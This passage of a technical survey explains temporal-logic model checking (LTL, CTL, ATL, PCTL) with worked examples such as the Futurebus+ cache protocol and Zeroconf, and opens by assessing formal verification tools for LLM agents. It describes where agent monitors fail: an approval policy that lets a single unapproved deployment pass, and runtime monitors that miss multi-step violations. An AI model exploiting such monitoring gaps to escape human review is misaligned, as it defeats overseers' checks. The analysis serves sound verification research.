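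The gap in the language affects at least one of the 15 example policies. A policy meant to ensure that deployments have approval is written as "deploy -> F approve", which puts the approval after the deployment. The automaton for this form also reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before any approval, so an agent that deploys once without approval and then stops would pass.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of their own, with 5 to 12 nodes each. They planted structural defects, such as dead ends, in five of the workflows, and the tool found them all. The temporal check also found a missing human review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. Xavier and colleagues advertise checks in under a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but the time they measured, about 105 milliseconds, covers only the structural checks. The largest product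 in the temporal checks had 24 node-state pairs. There is little reason to expect trouble on larger graphs, since 5,000 nodes and three automaton states make at most 15,000 pairs.

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers 23 LTL templates for agents' memory, tool calls, requests to outside services and interactions with people. Its experiments check recorded runs one at a time, although the title refers to model checking, so the results show nothing about runs the agent did not take. The benchmark has 15 scenarios of 8 to 42 steps. Checking whole runs after the fact missed two of the fifteen violations (13 per cent). A baseline that checks each action separately, without temporal logic, missed three, and the difference was not statistically significant. A monitor compiled from the LTL rules to work during the run missed fourteen, because many violations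 stretched over more steps than it looked ahead.

Checking a finite run against a formula is an exact computation, so the two misses must come from the formulas, the translation of events into basic facts, or bugs in the program. One template forbids deceptive answers to human questions. Its formula is trivial, but it relies on the basic fact "this response is deceptive", and no temporal logic can determine whether that is true.

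### How often the formula means what its author meant

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for LLM agents. It reports that verified systems have handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a software engineering task can take hundreds. The difficulty lies in covering all the plans an agent might produce, not in the length of a single plan, since the time to check one recorded run against a fixed formula grows linearly with its length. Static tools need the workflow graph in advance, but most deployed agents decide their next steps as they go.

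The survey identifies translation from natural language into logic as the main bottleneck. LLMs write syntactically valid LTL more than 90 per cent of the time, meaning that a tool can parse the formula, but the survey has no comparable figure for how often the formula is right. Its figures of 24.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 34.2 per cent for the best fine-tuned model come from one benchmark for PDDL, a language for planning problems. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "very low", and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models write LTL.

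It is easy to write a well-formed formula that misstates the login rule. A developer might write ¬access U auth, with the ordinary "until", but that formula also requires the customer to log in at some point, so a customer who only asks about opening hours (w₀ w₂ w₄) violates it. Another mistake is G (access → F auth), which puts the login after the access and so rejects the correct route through w₁. A model checker would evaluate either formula correctly, but neither expresses the rule the developer intended.

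A formal model generated by an LLM may not mean the same as the plan it was translated from. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) has an LLM translate plans into a formal model with LTL specifications. According to the survey, GPT-5 achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 96.3 per cent at judging whether plans were valid, but nobody checked whether the generated models preserved the plans' meaning.

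Fang avoids free translation by matching each sentence to a template. Every formula the matcher produced was valid, but the right template was among its first five suggestions for only 78 per cent of 23 test requirements. Someone who understands the formulas still has to choose among the suggestions.

### Which operators make LTL expensive

The login rule is easy to check, but checking LTL formulas in general is PSPACE-complete. Theorists have looked for the boundary between easy and hard cases by restricting which operators a formula may use, how deeply it may nest them and how many basic facts it may mention. Nesting depth counts temporal operators inside one another, so G (a → F b) has depth 2.

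Most of these results are about whether *some* run satisfies a formula, but a verifier must check whether *all* runs do. All runs satisfy φ exactly when no run satisfies ¬φ, so each result carries over to the other question. The complexity class stays the same for PSPACE and NL, but NP becomes coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a counterexample.

The table combines results from Sistla and Clarke (1985) and from Demri and Schnoebelen's *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (2002). Formulas can use negation anywhere, so a fragment with F can also express G.

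| Temporal operators and limits | Does some run satisfy φ? | Do all runs satisfy φ? |
|---|---|---|
| U, even at nesting depth 2 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| F and X, any depth | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| F and X, depth fixed at 1 or more | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| F alone, or X alone, any depth | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| U and X, no nesting | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
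| all operators, with depth and number of basic facts both fixed | NL-complete | NL-complete |

Limiting only the number of basic facts rarely makes checking easier. Checking is PSPACE-hard with two facts if formulas can use U, and with one if they can use F and X, because a sequence of states can encode many facts using only one or two.

The NP-hardness comes from requiring many events to occur in a single run. A propositional formula made of clauses such as (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) can be turned into a graph that passes through the variables in order and forks at each, with one branch for true and one for false. Each branch is labeled with the clauses it satisfies. A run is then an assignment of truth values, and some run satisfies F c₁ ∧ … ∧ F cₘ exactly when the propositional formula is satisfiable. The requirement that *n* alarms never all go off in the same run is the negation of a conjunction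 of this form, so checking it on all runs is coNP-complete.

The problem is in NP because a short run is always enough evidence. Demri and Schnoebelen show that in a formula without nesting, each temporal subformula depends on at most one position of the run. A checker can keep those positions and the paths between them, and cut the rest. The shortened run has at most about |φ| × |M| steps, followed by a loop of at most |M| steps.

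Nested "until" operators can force much longer runs. Demri and Schnoebelen prove this with quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every x there is a y such that …". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Their graph has the same forks, but after the last variable the run can jump back to an earlier fork and choose again. The LTL formula requires the run to take both branches for each variable introduced by "for every" before it goes back to an earlier variable. With thirty such variables, the run must work through 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations. Writing down such a run takes exponential time, but following it takes little memory.

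Formulas with only F and X can achieve the same effect by counting in binary, using nested X operators to compare each variable with its value in the next round. The nesting depth has to grow with the number of variables, so the construction fails once the depth is fixed. At a fixed depth *k*, a checker can expand the model so that each state also records the next *k* states. The current state then shows whether "a holds three steps from now" is true, so the formula no longer needs X. The expanded model has size about |M|ᵏ⁺¹.

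Michael Bauland and co-authors also restricted the Boolean operators, an approach that grew out of Emil Post's classification of Boolean functions (Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026). Checking whether some run satisfies a formula built from F and "or" is only a reachability problem, since F (a ∨ b) is the same as F a ∨ F b. The problem is already NP-hard for formulas built from F and "and", by the construction with clauses. Bauland and co-authors settled almost every case, and each fragment they settled was either NP-hard or in NL.

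Asking whether all runs satisfy a specification, rather than whether some run does, swaps the effects of "and" and "or" on difficulty. A long list of invariants joined by "and", G a ∧ G b ∧ …, is easy to check, but checking a list joined by "or", G a ∨ G b ∨ …, is coNP-complete. Developers should therefore be careful with rules that offer many ways to comply.

Nicolas Markey showed that adding the past counterparts of the permitted future operators generally leaves the complexity class unchanged, even in small fragments. With O for "now or at some earlier point", the login rule becomes G (access → O auth), which many people find easier to read. Fang uses a past operator to require approval just before a high-risk tool call, while Agentproof has no past operators.

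### Automata for bad prefixes

The three-state automaton for the login rule reaches q₂ exactly on the rule's bad prefixes, the finite sequences that violate the rule however they continue. But Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in 2001 that for other safety formulas, an automaton for all the bad prefixes may need doubly exponentially many states in the size of the formula.

They also showed that a model checker usually needs only an automaton that detects at least one bad prefix of every violating run, which takes only 2^O(|φ|) states. The formula G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)) illustrates the difference. X q ∧ X ¬q can never hold, so a run violates the formula as soon as p is false. An automaton that unrolls the formula detects the violation one step later, after reading the value of q.

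A model checker still finds the violation despite the delay. But a guard that should block an agent's tool call may detect the violation only after the call has gone through. A guard also reads a single run as it happens and has no way to choose the right transitions in advance, so it needs a deterministic automaton or has to track all the possible states of a nondeterministic one. Making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential blowup in size. The login rule avoids both problems because its small automaton is already deterministic and detects the violation at the access.

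### Sessions that end

Most agent sessions end, so Dantas and colleagues define the safety of a plan using LTL over finite runs. The syntax is the same, but F b requires b to hold by the end of the run, and X φ is false at the last position. Some formulas change meaning. For example, G F b, which requires b to hold infinitely often on an infinite run, now requires only that b hold at the last position.

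A violation of G (deploy → F approve) can now be seen when the session ends and a deployment still has no later approval. Agentproof's automaton for this form ignores the end of the session, so it lets through a single deployment without approval.

Checking LTL over finite runs is PSPACE-complete for systems whose runs all terminate, the same as for ordinary LTL. In 2023, Suguman Bansal and co-authors showed that it is EXPSPACE-complete for systems that never terminate, where a run satisfies a formula if *some* finite beginning of it does. They were studying controllers that other tools had generated from such formulas. The non-terminating case is provably harder because PSPACE is strictly contained in EXPSPACE.

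Checking takes more memory when a system never terminates because the counterexamples are different. In a terminating system, a counterexample is one finished run that violates the formula, and the checker can guess it while storing a single automaton state. In a system that never terminates, a counterexample is an infinite run on which every finite beginning violates the formula. The checker must rule out every way the automaton might accept each beginning, so it has to track a set of automaton states. That set can contain exponentially many states, which take exponential memory to store. For an agent that runs as a permanent service, it is safer to write the rules in ordinary LTL or to define where each session ends.

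### Do real specifications fall in the cheap fragments?

In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a survey of 555 specifications written for finite-state verification. Of these, 511, or 92 per cent, fitted a small catalogue of patterns. The most common was response, G (a → F b), with 245 examples. Another 119 required something to hold throughout, and 85 required something never to happen. Together, these three patterns cover 81 per cent of the survey. Precedence, the pattern of the login rule, had 26 examples.

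Demri and Schnoebelen tried to explain why LTL tools work so well in practice. They concluded that the usual explanation, shallow nesting, is not enough, because checking formulas with the until operator (U) is already PSPACE-complete at nesting depth 2. A catalogue of patterns is more restrictive because each pattern fixes both the nesting depth and the number of basic facts, which brings the problem down to NL on an explicit model. If the model is a product of components, the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of components.

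The newer counts for agents support the same conclusion, but much more weakly. All 15 of Agentproof's policies fit its seven forms. Five are responses, three forbid an event, two set a deadline, and the other five are chains, "until" rules and combinations. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the same team designed the language and wrote the policies, so requirements that did not fit were unlikely to come up. They call for a survey of requirements from agents in production.

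## Branching-time logic and fairness in the Futurebus+ cache protocol

LTL describes single runs, so it cannot express the requirement that a system can always reset. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University needed such a requirement in the early 1990s, when they checked Futurebus+, a draft IEEE standard for the bus that connects the processors and memories of a high-performance computer. They wrote their requirements in the branching-time logic CTL and used SMV, a model checker that Kenneth McMillan had developed there for his doctorate. *Verification of the Futurebus+ Cache Coherence Protocol* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 1993) first reported the work. *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long) describes the model and explains two of the errors found in the protocol.

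### The protocol and the model

Each processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory of its own. When one processor changes its copy, the others must stop using theirs. In Futurebus+, every cache watches all the transactions on its bus and updates its own copies accordingly. The protocol works on cache lines, which are blocks of consecutive memory, and a line can be in four states in a given cache:

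- invalid: the cache has no valid copy
- shared-unmodified: the cache may read its copy, and other caches may have copies too
- exclusive-unmodified: no other cache has a copy, and this one has not been changed
- exclusive-modified: this cache has the only valid copy and may write to it

In larger machines, bridges connect several buses. A bridge has an agent on each bus that stands in for the processors and memory on the other side. If a response has to come from another bus, the agent splits the transaction by freeing the bus at once and sending the response later. Other requests can arrive in between, which makes the protocol hard to debug.

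The researchers simplified the protocol before they checked it. Each step of their model is a complete bus transaction, and the signals exchanged to carry it out are omitted. The model has a single cache line, because transactions on one line cannot affect another, and that line holds one bit of data. The model also leaves out parity errors and two commands for direct memory transfers. Processors can issue requests at any time, responses can take arbitrarily long, and any processor may get the bus next. The model allows both choices wherever the standard uses "may" to describe what a device does.

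The requirements for caches p₁ and p₂ and memory m were, with slightly shortened names:

- AG (p₁.writable → ¬p₂.readable): if one cache may write to the line, no other cache has a valid copy.
- AG (p₁.readable ∧ p₂.readable → p₁.data = p₂.data): two valid copies agree.
- AG (p.readable ∧ ¬m.modified → p.data = m.data): if memory is up to date, every valid copy agrees with it.
- AG EF p.readable ∧ AG EF p.writable: a cache can always still get read access and write access.

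The first three are invariants, which LTL can express just as well with G. Only the last one needs a branching-time logic.

The largest configuration had three buses, eight processors and more than 10³⁰ states, according to *Symbolic techniques for formally verifying industrial systems* (Campos, Clarke and Minea, 1997). SMV could handle this many states because it stores sets of states symbolically, as binary decision diagrams.

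### Two errors in the draft standard

The first error can occur with only one bus and two processors, A and B. A has an exclusive-unmodified copy, and B requests a writable copy. A splits the transaction so that it can invalidate its copy later. Meanwhile, memory supplies the data, and B's copy becomes shared-unmodified. The draft allowed A to then switch to exclusive-modified and write to the line, which leaves B with outdated data marked as valid. The researchers proposed requiring A to change to shared-unmodified when it splits the transaction. This change also fixed several related errors.

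The second error is a deadlock. Processors A and B are on one bus, C is on another, and all three have shared-unmodified copies.

1. A and C each issue a command that tells the other caches to invalidate their copies. B and the bridge both split A's transaction, and the bridge also splits C's.
2. The bridge detects that the two commands conflict. Under the draft standard, its agent on A's bus must resolve the conflict by invalidating A's copy.
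3. When the agent tries to do so, B signals that a transaction on this line is already in progress. The agent must now wait until it sees a completed response.
4. B invalidates its copy and sends its response, but the agent splits that too, because C's copy is still valid. No completed response can occur any more, so the agent waits for ever.

After this, A can never get write access, so AG EF p.writable is false. Letting the agent stop waiting when it detects that B has finished fixes the problem.

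Clarke (1994), in *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, wrote that this was apparently the first time formal methods had found nontrivial errors in an IEEE standard. The errors are strong evidence because anyone can follow them in the text of the standard. The checks that passed are weaker evidence because they cover only particular configurations and prove nothing about a machine with nine processors. *A Platform for Combining Deductive with Algorithmic Verification* reports that TLV, a later tool built on SMV, found another bug in Futurebus+.

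The model's extra paths also affect some requirements differently from others. An invariant that holds on all paths of a model also holds on all paths of a real machine whose behaviour the model includes. But AG EF p.writable might hold in the model only because of a path the real machine lacks. Clarke, Grumberg and Long note that abstraction reliably preserves formulas of ACTL, the part of CTL without "on some path".

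### CTL and the labelling algorithm

In CTL, a path quantifier, A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"), stands directly in front of every temporal operator:

φ ::= *p* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | AX φ | EX φ | A[φ U φ] | E[φ U φ]

A CTL formula is true or false at a state, not on a run. AX φ holds at a state if φ holds at all its successors, and EX φ if φ holds at at least one of them. A[φ U ψ] holds if every path from the state satisfies φ U ψ, and E[φ U ψ] if some path does. The remaining operators are abbreviations. EF φ stands for E[true U φ], AF φ for A[true U φ], AG φ for ¬EF ¬φ, and EG φ for ¬AF ¬φ.

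Here is a four-state model of one cache that asks for write access, with a deadlock like the one in the draft standard:

| State | What is happening | Facts true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | the cache has a shared copy | readable | c₀, c₁ |
| c₁ | it has requested write access | waiting | c₂, c₃ |
| c₂ | it has write access | readable, writable | c₀ |
| c₃ | its request has collided with another | waiting, collision | c₃ |

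Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave an algorithm that labels every state with the subformulas true there, from the shortest to the longest. To label E[φ U ψ], it starts with the states where ψ holds and works backwards through states where φ holds. For AG EF writable, written out as ¬EF ¬EF writable, it does the following:

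| Subformula | States that get the label, in order |
|---|---|
| writable | c₂ |
| EF writable | c₂, c₁, c₀ |
| ¬EF writable | c₃ |
| EF ¬EF writable | c₃, c₁, c₀, c₂ |
| ¬EF ¬EF writable | none |

The initial state c₀ does not get the last label, so the requirement fails. If a repair adds a transition from c₃ to c₂, EF writable holds in all four states, the next two rows are empty, and every state gets the last label.

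For A[φ U ψ], the algorithm searches forwards and depth-first. To check AF writable at c₁ in the repaired model, it goes to c₂, where "writable" is true, and then to c₃, where it is false. One successor of c₃ is c₃ itself, which is already on the search path, so the algorithm has found a loop that never reaches write access. It therefore labels neither c₃ nor c₁ with AF writable.

Each subformula takes one pass over the states and transitions, so the total time is proportional to

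|M| × |φ|.

For the faulty model, this bound is (4 + 6) × 5 = 50. For a 40-node formula on the traffic-light crossing, which has size 13, it is 13 × 40 = 520, whereas the bound for LTL was more than 14 trillion.

Model checking CTL is P-complete. The hardness proof turns a Boolean circuit into a model in which each gate is a state and its successors are its inputs. AX then acts as an "and" gate, since it requires a formula to hold in all successors, and EX acts as an "or" gate, since it requires the formula to hold in at least one. When the two kinds of gate alternate in layers, a formula of the form AX EX AX EX … *p* computes the circuit's output. Complexity theorists believe that P-complete problems cannot be solved in logarithmic memory, and that parallel computers cannot speed them up dramatically.

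### What each logic can express

As the crossing example showed, CTL can express "a reset is possible from every reachable state", but LTL cannot. LTL can express F G *p*, "eventually always *p*", which is useful for systems that should settle into a good state after a disturbance. CTL has no equivalent formula, although two of its formulas look similar.

AF AG *p* is too strong. Suppose that *p* holds in states a and c but not in b, and the transitions are a → a, a → b, b → c and c → c. Every run from a either stays there or passes through b once and ends in c, so F G *p* holds. But on the run that stays in a, the system can always move to b, so AG *p* is never true and AF AG *p* fails.

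AF EG *p* is too weak to replace F G *p*. If b leads back to a instead of c, the run a b a b … violates F G *p*, but AF EG *p* still holds because the system could stay at a forever, which makes EG *p* true there.

Emerson and Joseph Halpern proved that no other CTL formula works either. They showed that ECTL, which adds the condition "on some path, *p* holds infinitely often" to CTL, is strictly more expressive than CTL. The added condition is the negation of "on all paths, eventually always not *p*", so CTL cannot express that either.

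Some requirements can be expressed in both logics. For example, G F *p* in LTL means the same as AG AF *p* in CTL. Clarke and Draghicescu showed that a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent exactly when deleting all its path quantifiers leaves its meaning unchanged. In almost four decades, nobody has found an algorithm that decides whether an LTL formula has a CTL equivalent.

Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL*, solved the problem for CTL with added past operators such as "since". They proved that an LTL formula has an equivalent in this larger logic exactly when a *deterministic* Büchi automaton can recognise its runs. Researchers already knew how to decide whether such an automaton exists using exponential memory. None exists for F G *p*, because it would have to guess when *p* has been false for the last time. An algorithm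 that decides when a formula of the larger logic has an equivalent without past operators would be enough to settle the question for ordinary CTL.

### Simple fairness constraints

The specification AG (waiting → AF writable) requires that a waiting cache eventually get write access. The repaired cache model still fails it, because the model can stay in c₃ forever. This is possible only because the model sets no limit on how long a bridge takes to resolve a collision. An engineer who knows that every collision ends can exclude runs that stay in c₃ forever with a fairness assumption, a condition that a run must meet to count as realistic.

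CTL cannot express even the simple requirement that *p* eventually holds on all fair paths. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla therefore kept CTL's syntax and changed the meaning of its path quantifiers, A and E. The user lists sets of states G₁, …, Gₖ, and A and E range only over paths that visit each set infinitely often. SMV provides this through its FAIRNESS statement.

To find the fair paths, the algorithm computes the strongly connected components of the graph, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. A component with at least one transition inside it is fair if it contains a state from every Gᵢ, because a path can then cycle through all the sets. A fair path starts at a state exactly when that state can reach a fair component.

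For the repaired cache, let G₁ be the states without a collision. To check AF writable, the algorithm removes c₂ and looks for fair components among the remaining states. The loop at c₃ is unfair and the loop at c₀ is fair, so AF writable fails only at c₀. The cache is not waiting there, so the requirement AG (waiting → AF writable) now holds. The running time grows at most linearly with the number of constraints, so checking still takes polynomial time.

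A false fairness assumption can hide errors. In the unrepaired model, the collision never ends, so the same constraint makes every path into c₃ unfair. The path quantifiers then exclude these paths, and even AG EF writable holds despite the deadlock. Before relying on such a result, a user should check that every reachable state starts a fair path.

Another way to exclude unrealistic delays is to build a limit into the model. Campos and colleagues did this for the PCI bus, which connected the parts of personal computers at the time. If other devices could cancel a transaction any number of times, it might never finish, so the researchers limited the number of cancellations and the amount of data per transaction. In a simpler model without cancellation, they found that every device eventually got to use the bus when the devices took turns. With fixed priorities, the device with the highest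 priority could keep all the others waiting forever.

### Stronger fairness and its cost

Some assumptions are conditional, such as "a device that keeps requesting the bus will keep getting it". In LTL this is G F request → G F grant, and the usual name for it is strong fairness. Emerson and Chin-Laung Lei showed in 1987 that lists of such conditions can still be handled in polynomial time. The cost rises when users can combine conditions freely, as they can in these extensions of CTL:

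| Logic | What it adds to CTL | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| CTL with simple fairness, ECTL | "infinitely often" conditions | P-complete |
| CTL+ | "and", "or" and "not" between temporal operators under one quantifier | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| FCTL | any Boolean combination of "infinitely often" conditions as a fairness constraint | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| CTL* | any LTL formula after a quantifier, with further quantifiers inside it | PSPACE-complete |

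Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by calling a solver for NP problems, where each call may depend on earlier answers. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2001) proved the two results for this class in *Model checking CTL+ and FCTL is hard*, correcting an earlier claim that FCTL model checking was NP-complete.

Every property expressible in CTL+ is also expressible in CTL, but some need much longer formulas in CTL. The formula E (F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ) means that *n* alarms can all go off in one run. The obvious translation into CTL lists every possible order of the alarms, and ten alarms have more than 3.6 million orders. Thomas Wilke proved in 1999 that for some CTL+ formulas, every equivalent CTL formula is exponentially longer.

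Laroussinie and colleagues prove the upper bound using short paths, as in the NP algorithm for LTL without nesting. Their algorithm labels the states with formulas, starting with the innermost, and calls an NP solver at each stage to search for a short path.

The proof of the lower bound starts from a chain of satisfiability questions in which each question can depend on the answers to earlier ones. A path through a graph of forks, like the one in the hardness proofs for LTL, can show that a formula is satisfiable, but not that it is unsatisfiable. Whenever the path marks an answer as "no", a nested CTL+ formula therefore checks that no other path could give "yes". In the FCTL version, the graph loops back to its start, and the fairness constraint requires that a path eventually stops using one of the two branches at each fork. This constraint alone forces a consistent choice of truth values.

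Fairness is a condition on whole runs, so adding it to CTL brings the complexity of model checking closer to that of LTL. If the fairness assumption can be any LTL formula α, checking whether a state has a fair run means checking whether some run from it satisfies α, which is PSPACE-complete. The exponential factor in the running time depends on the length of α, so checking remains practical with a short assumption even if the CTL requirement is long. CTL* allows such conditions anywhere in a formula. Its model-checking algorithm runs an LTL checker on the innermost formulas, stores the results as labels and works outwards, so its complexity class is no higher than that of LTL.

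### What a group of agents can force

"On some path" doesn't specify who must cooperate to produce that path. In the repaired model, the cache decides when to request access, while the bus and the bridge decide how long it waits. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in 1997 to make such distinctions. The ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *p* means that the agents in group A have strategies that guarantee *p* eventually, whatever the other agents do. CTL is a special case, since its quantifier E corresponds to the group of all agents and its quantifier A to the empty group.

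The world model is now a game in which the agents' joint moves determine the next state. The labelling algorithm still works if each step backwards adds only states from which the group can *force* the next state into the set. For ⟨⟨cache⟩⟩ F writable, the algorithm starts with c₂ and adds nothing, because the bus could send the request from c₁ to c₃ and the bridge could leave it there. For ⟨⟨cache, bridge⟩⟩ F writable, it first adds c₃, because the bridge can choose to move from there to c₂. It then adds c₁, since both its successors are in the set, and finally c₀.

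Checking a formula on an explicit game again takes time proportional to the size of the model times the size of the formula, and the problem is P-complete. But an explicit game can be large because it lists every combination of moves. Ten agents with three moves each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations in a single state.

ATL* allows any LTL formula as the group's goal, and checking an ATL* formula is 2EXPTIME-complete. A strategy, like a guard on a running agent, can depend only on what has happened so far, so the checker needs a deterministic automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the size of the goal.

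These results assume that every agent sees the full state. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Laurențiu Țiplea proved in 2011 that model checking even plain ATL is undecidable if agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen. Two agents on the same side may have seen different things, and neither knows exactly what the other knows. The proof constructs a game that they can win only by producing the successive steps of a Turing machine's computation, while the opponent tests whether their separate answers are consistent. The problem is still decidable for a single agent, because the checker can keep track of the set of states that the agent considers possible. It is also decidable if strategies depend only on what the agents currently see. A solver can then guess a strategy and check it with the CTL algorithm, and the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete.

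The policies in the guaranteed safe AI proposal map whole histories of observations to actions, so they are the kind of strategies that make ATL undecidable. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a team of such policies exists that guarantees a goal. But if the policies are already written as finite-state programs, an engineer can combine them with a finite world model into an ordinary graph and check the graph.

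## Probabilistic logics and the Zeroconf address protocol

When a laptop joins a network that has no central server to hand out addresses, it can use the IPv4 Zeroconf protocol to choose one. It picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends probes to check whether another device already uses it. If an answer arrives, the laptop starts again with a new random address. If a fixed number of probes go unanswered, it keeps the address. Probes and answers can get lost, so two devices may end up sharing an address. An engineer can use LTL or CTL to check whether such a collision is possible, but not how likely it is.

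### One collision in six billion starts

Putting a number on the risk requires a Markov chain, which is a Kripke structure in which every transition has a probability and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. Hölzl and Nipkow (2012), in *Interactive verification of Markov chains*, describe a chain for Zeroconf with three parameters. The chance that another device already uses the chosen address is q, the chance that a probe to a used address goes unanswered is p, and the number of probes is n. For n = 4 the chain has seven states:

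| State | What is happening | Facts true in it | Next states and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | the device picks an address | none | ok: 1 − q, probe 1: q |
| probe 1, 2, 3 | the address is in use, and the device has sent this probe | conflict | start: 1 − p, next probe: p |
| probe 4 | the address is in use, and the device has sent its last probe | conflict | start: 1 − p, error: p |
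| ok | the device has an address of its own | ok | ok: 1 |
| error | two devices share an address | error | error: 1 |

A real device sends its probes even when the address is free, because it cannot detect this in advance. The model leaves those probes out because no device can answer them.

Let x be the probability of reaching the error state from the start. The device picks a used address with probability q. All n probes then go unanswered with probability pⁿ, which leads to the error. Otherwise the device returns to the start, where the probability of an error is x again. So

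x = q (pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ) x),

and solving for x gives

x = q pⁿ / (1 − q (1 − pⁿ)).

If 1,000 devices are already on the network, q is 1000/65024, or about 0.015. With p = 0.01 and n = 4, x is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or fewer than one collision per six billion starts. With a single probe, x would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and each further probe divides the risk by about a hundred.

The factor pⁿ assumes that losses are independent. If interference blocked all four probes in one out of ten thousand conflicts, x would rise by a factor of ten thousand, to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. No check of the original chain could reveal this, because the chain does not model interference.

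### The requirement in PCTL

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) and its model-checking algorithm in an article of 1994. PCTL replaces CTL's path quantifiers with bounds on probability. It has formulas φ about states and formulas ψ about runs:

φ ::= *a* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈r(ψ)

ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ

Here *a* is a basic fact, ⋈ is a comparison such as ≤ or ≥, r is a number between 0 and 1, and k is a number of steps. P⋈r(ψ) holds at a state if the probability that a run from that state satisfies ψ meets the bound ⋈ r. The probability of a finite beginning of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, and these products determine the probability of every set of runs that a formula can describe.

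A manufacturer who accepts at most one collision in a billion starts would write

P≤10⁻⁹(F error),

and the chain satisfies this with room to spare. A step bound can limit how long the device takes. P≥0.999(F≤3 ok) means that the device has an address of its own within three transitions with probability at least 0.999. It gets one at the first attempt with probability 0.9846. With probability 0.0150, the first address is in use, the first probe gets an answer and the second address is free, which takes three transitions. The total is 0.9996, so this requirement holds too.

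Requiring probability 1 is weaker than requiring "on all paths" in CTL. One run of the chain alternates between start and probe 1 forever, so the CTL formula AF (ok ∨ error) is false. But all the endless runs together have probability 0, so P≥1(F (ok ∨ error)) is true. An engineer had to add a fairness constraint to exclude endless delays from the Futurebus+ model, whereas the probabilities in a Markov chain exclude them without any extra assumption.

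### Linear equations for Markov chains

Hansson and Jonsson's algorithm labels states with subformulas from the innermost outwards, as the CTL algorithm does. For P⋈r(ψ) it must first calculate a probability at every state. In the Zeroconf chain, let x₀ be the probability of reaching the error from the start, and xᵢ the probability from the state called probe i. Then

- x₀ = q x₁
- xᵢ = p xᵢ₊₁ + (1 − p) x₀ for i = 1, 2, 3
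- x₄ = p + (1 − p) x₀

These are five linear equations in five unknowns, and solving them gives the formula above. The state "ok" would add the equation x = x, which every number satisfies. The algorithm therefore first searches the graph for states that cannot reach the error and sets their probabilities to 0. The equations then have exactly one solution.

Gaussian elimination solves N linear equations in about N³ arithmetic operations, and the length of the numbers involved grows only polynomially. A formula of size |φ| needs at most |φ| such calculations. An "until" bounded by k steps needs only k rounds of multiplying by the transition probabilities, without solving equations. Checking PCTL on a Markov chain therefore takes polynomial time in the size of the model and the formula, as long as k is not huge.

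A model checker gives this answer for one choice of q, p and n at a time. Hölzl and Nipkow instead proved the general formula in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so it holds for any number of probes. The proof took a couple of days and about 260 lines, and required someone who knew how to use Isabelle.

### Open choices and linear programs

Often nobody can justify a single value of p. Suppose a probe goes unanswered with probability 0.01 when the network is quiet and 0.1 when it is busy, and the modeller doesn't know how often it is busy. A Markov decision process (MDP) can include both values without specifying how often each applies. At each probe, the environment chooses one of the two values, and the probe then goes unanswered with that probability. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models for guaranteed safe AI can leave probabilities open in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness Verification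 and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) studies a more hostile environment for Zeroconf, in which an attacker makes the newcomer less likely to hear about a conflict.

A policy is a rule for making the choices. Fixing a policy gives every set of runs a probability again. In 1995 Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro gave algorithms for PCTL on such models, where P≤r(ψ) means that the probability is at most r under *every* policy. The checker has to find the highest probability that any policy can achieve, or the lowest if the bound is a minimum. PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, can also report this highest or lowest probability. One benchmark in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2018) uses the query "Pmin=? [F configured]" to compute the lowest probability that a Zeroconf device obtains an address.

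In our example, the worst policy keeps the network busy all the time. The probability of a collision is then about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the requirement of 10⁻⁹ fails.

Trying out all policies would be hopeless, since a thousand states with two choices each allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies even if each choice depends only on the current state. A linear program finds the maximum directly. It has a variable x_s for each state s, fixed at 1 for the error and at 0 wherever the error is unreachable, and it looks for the values with the smallest sum that satisfy

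x_s ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) x_s′ for every state s and every choice a,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after choice a. Each choice contributes one inequality, so the program is about as large as the model. Linear programs can take polynomial time to solve, so PCTL model checking on MDPs is polynomial too, again unless k is huge. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013), which first appeared in 1995, adds that the problem is P-complete and that the linear-programming methods with proven polynomial bounds were impractical for most MDPs.

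### When value iteration stops too early

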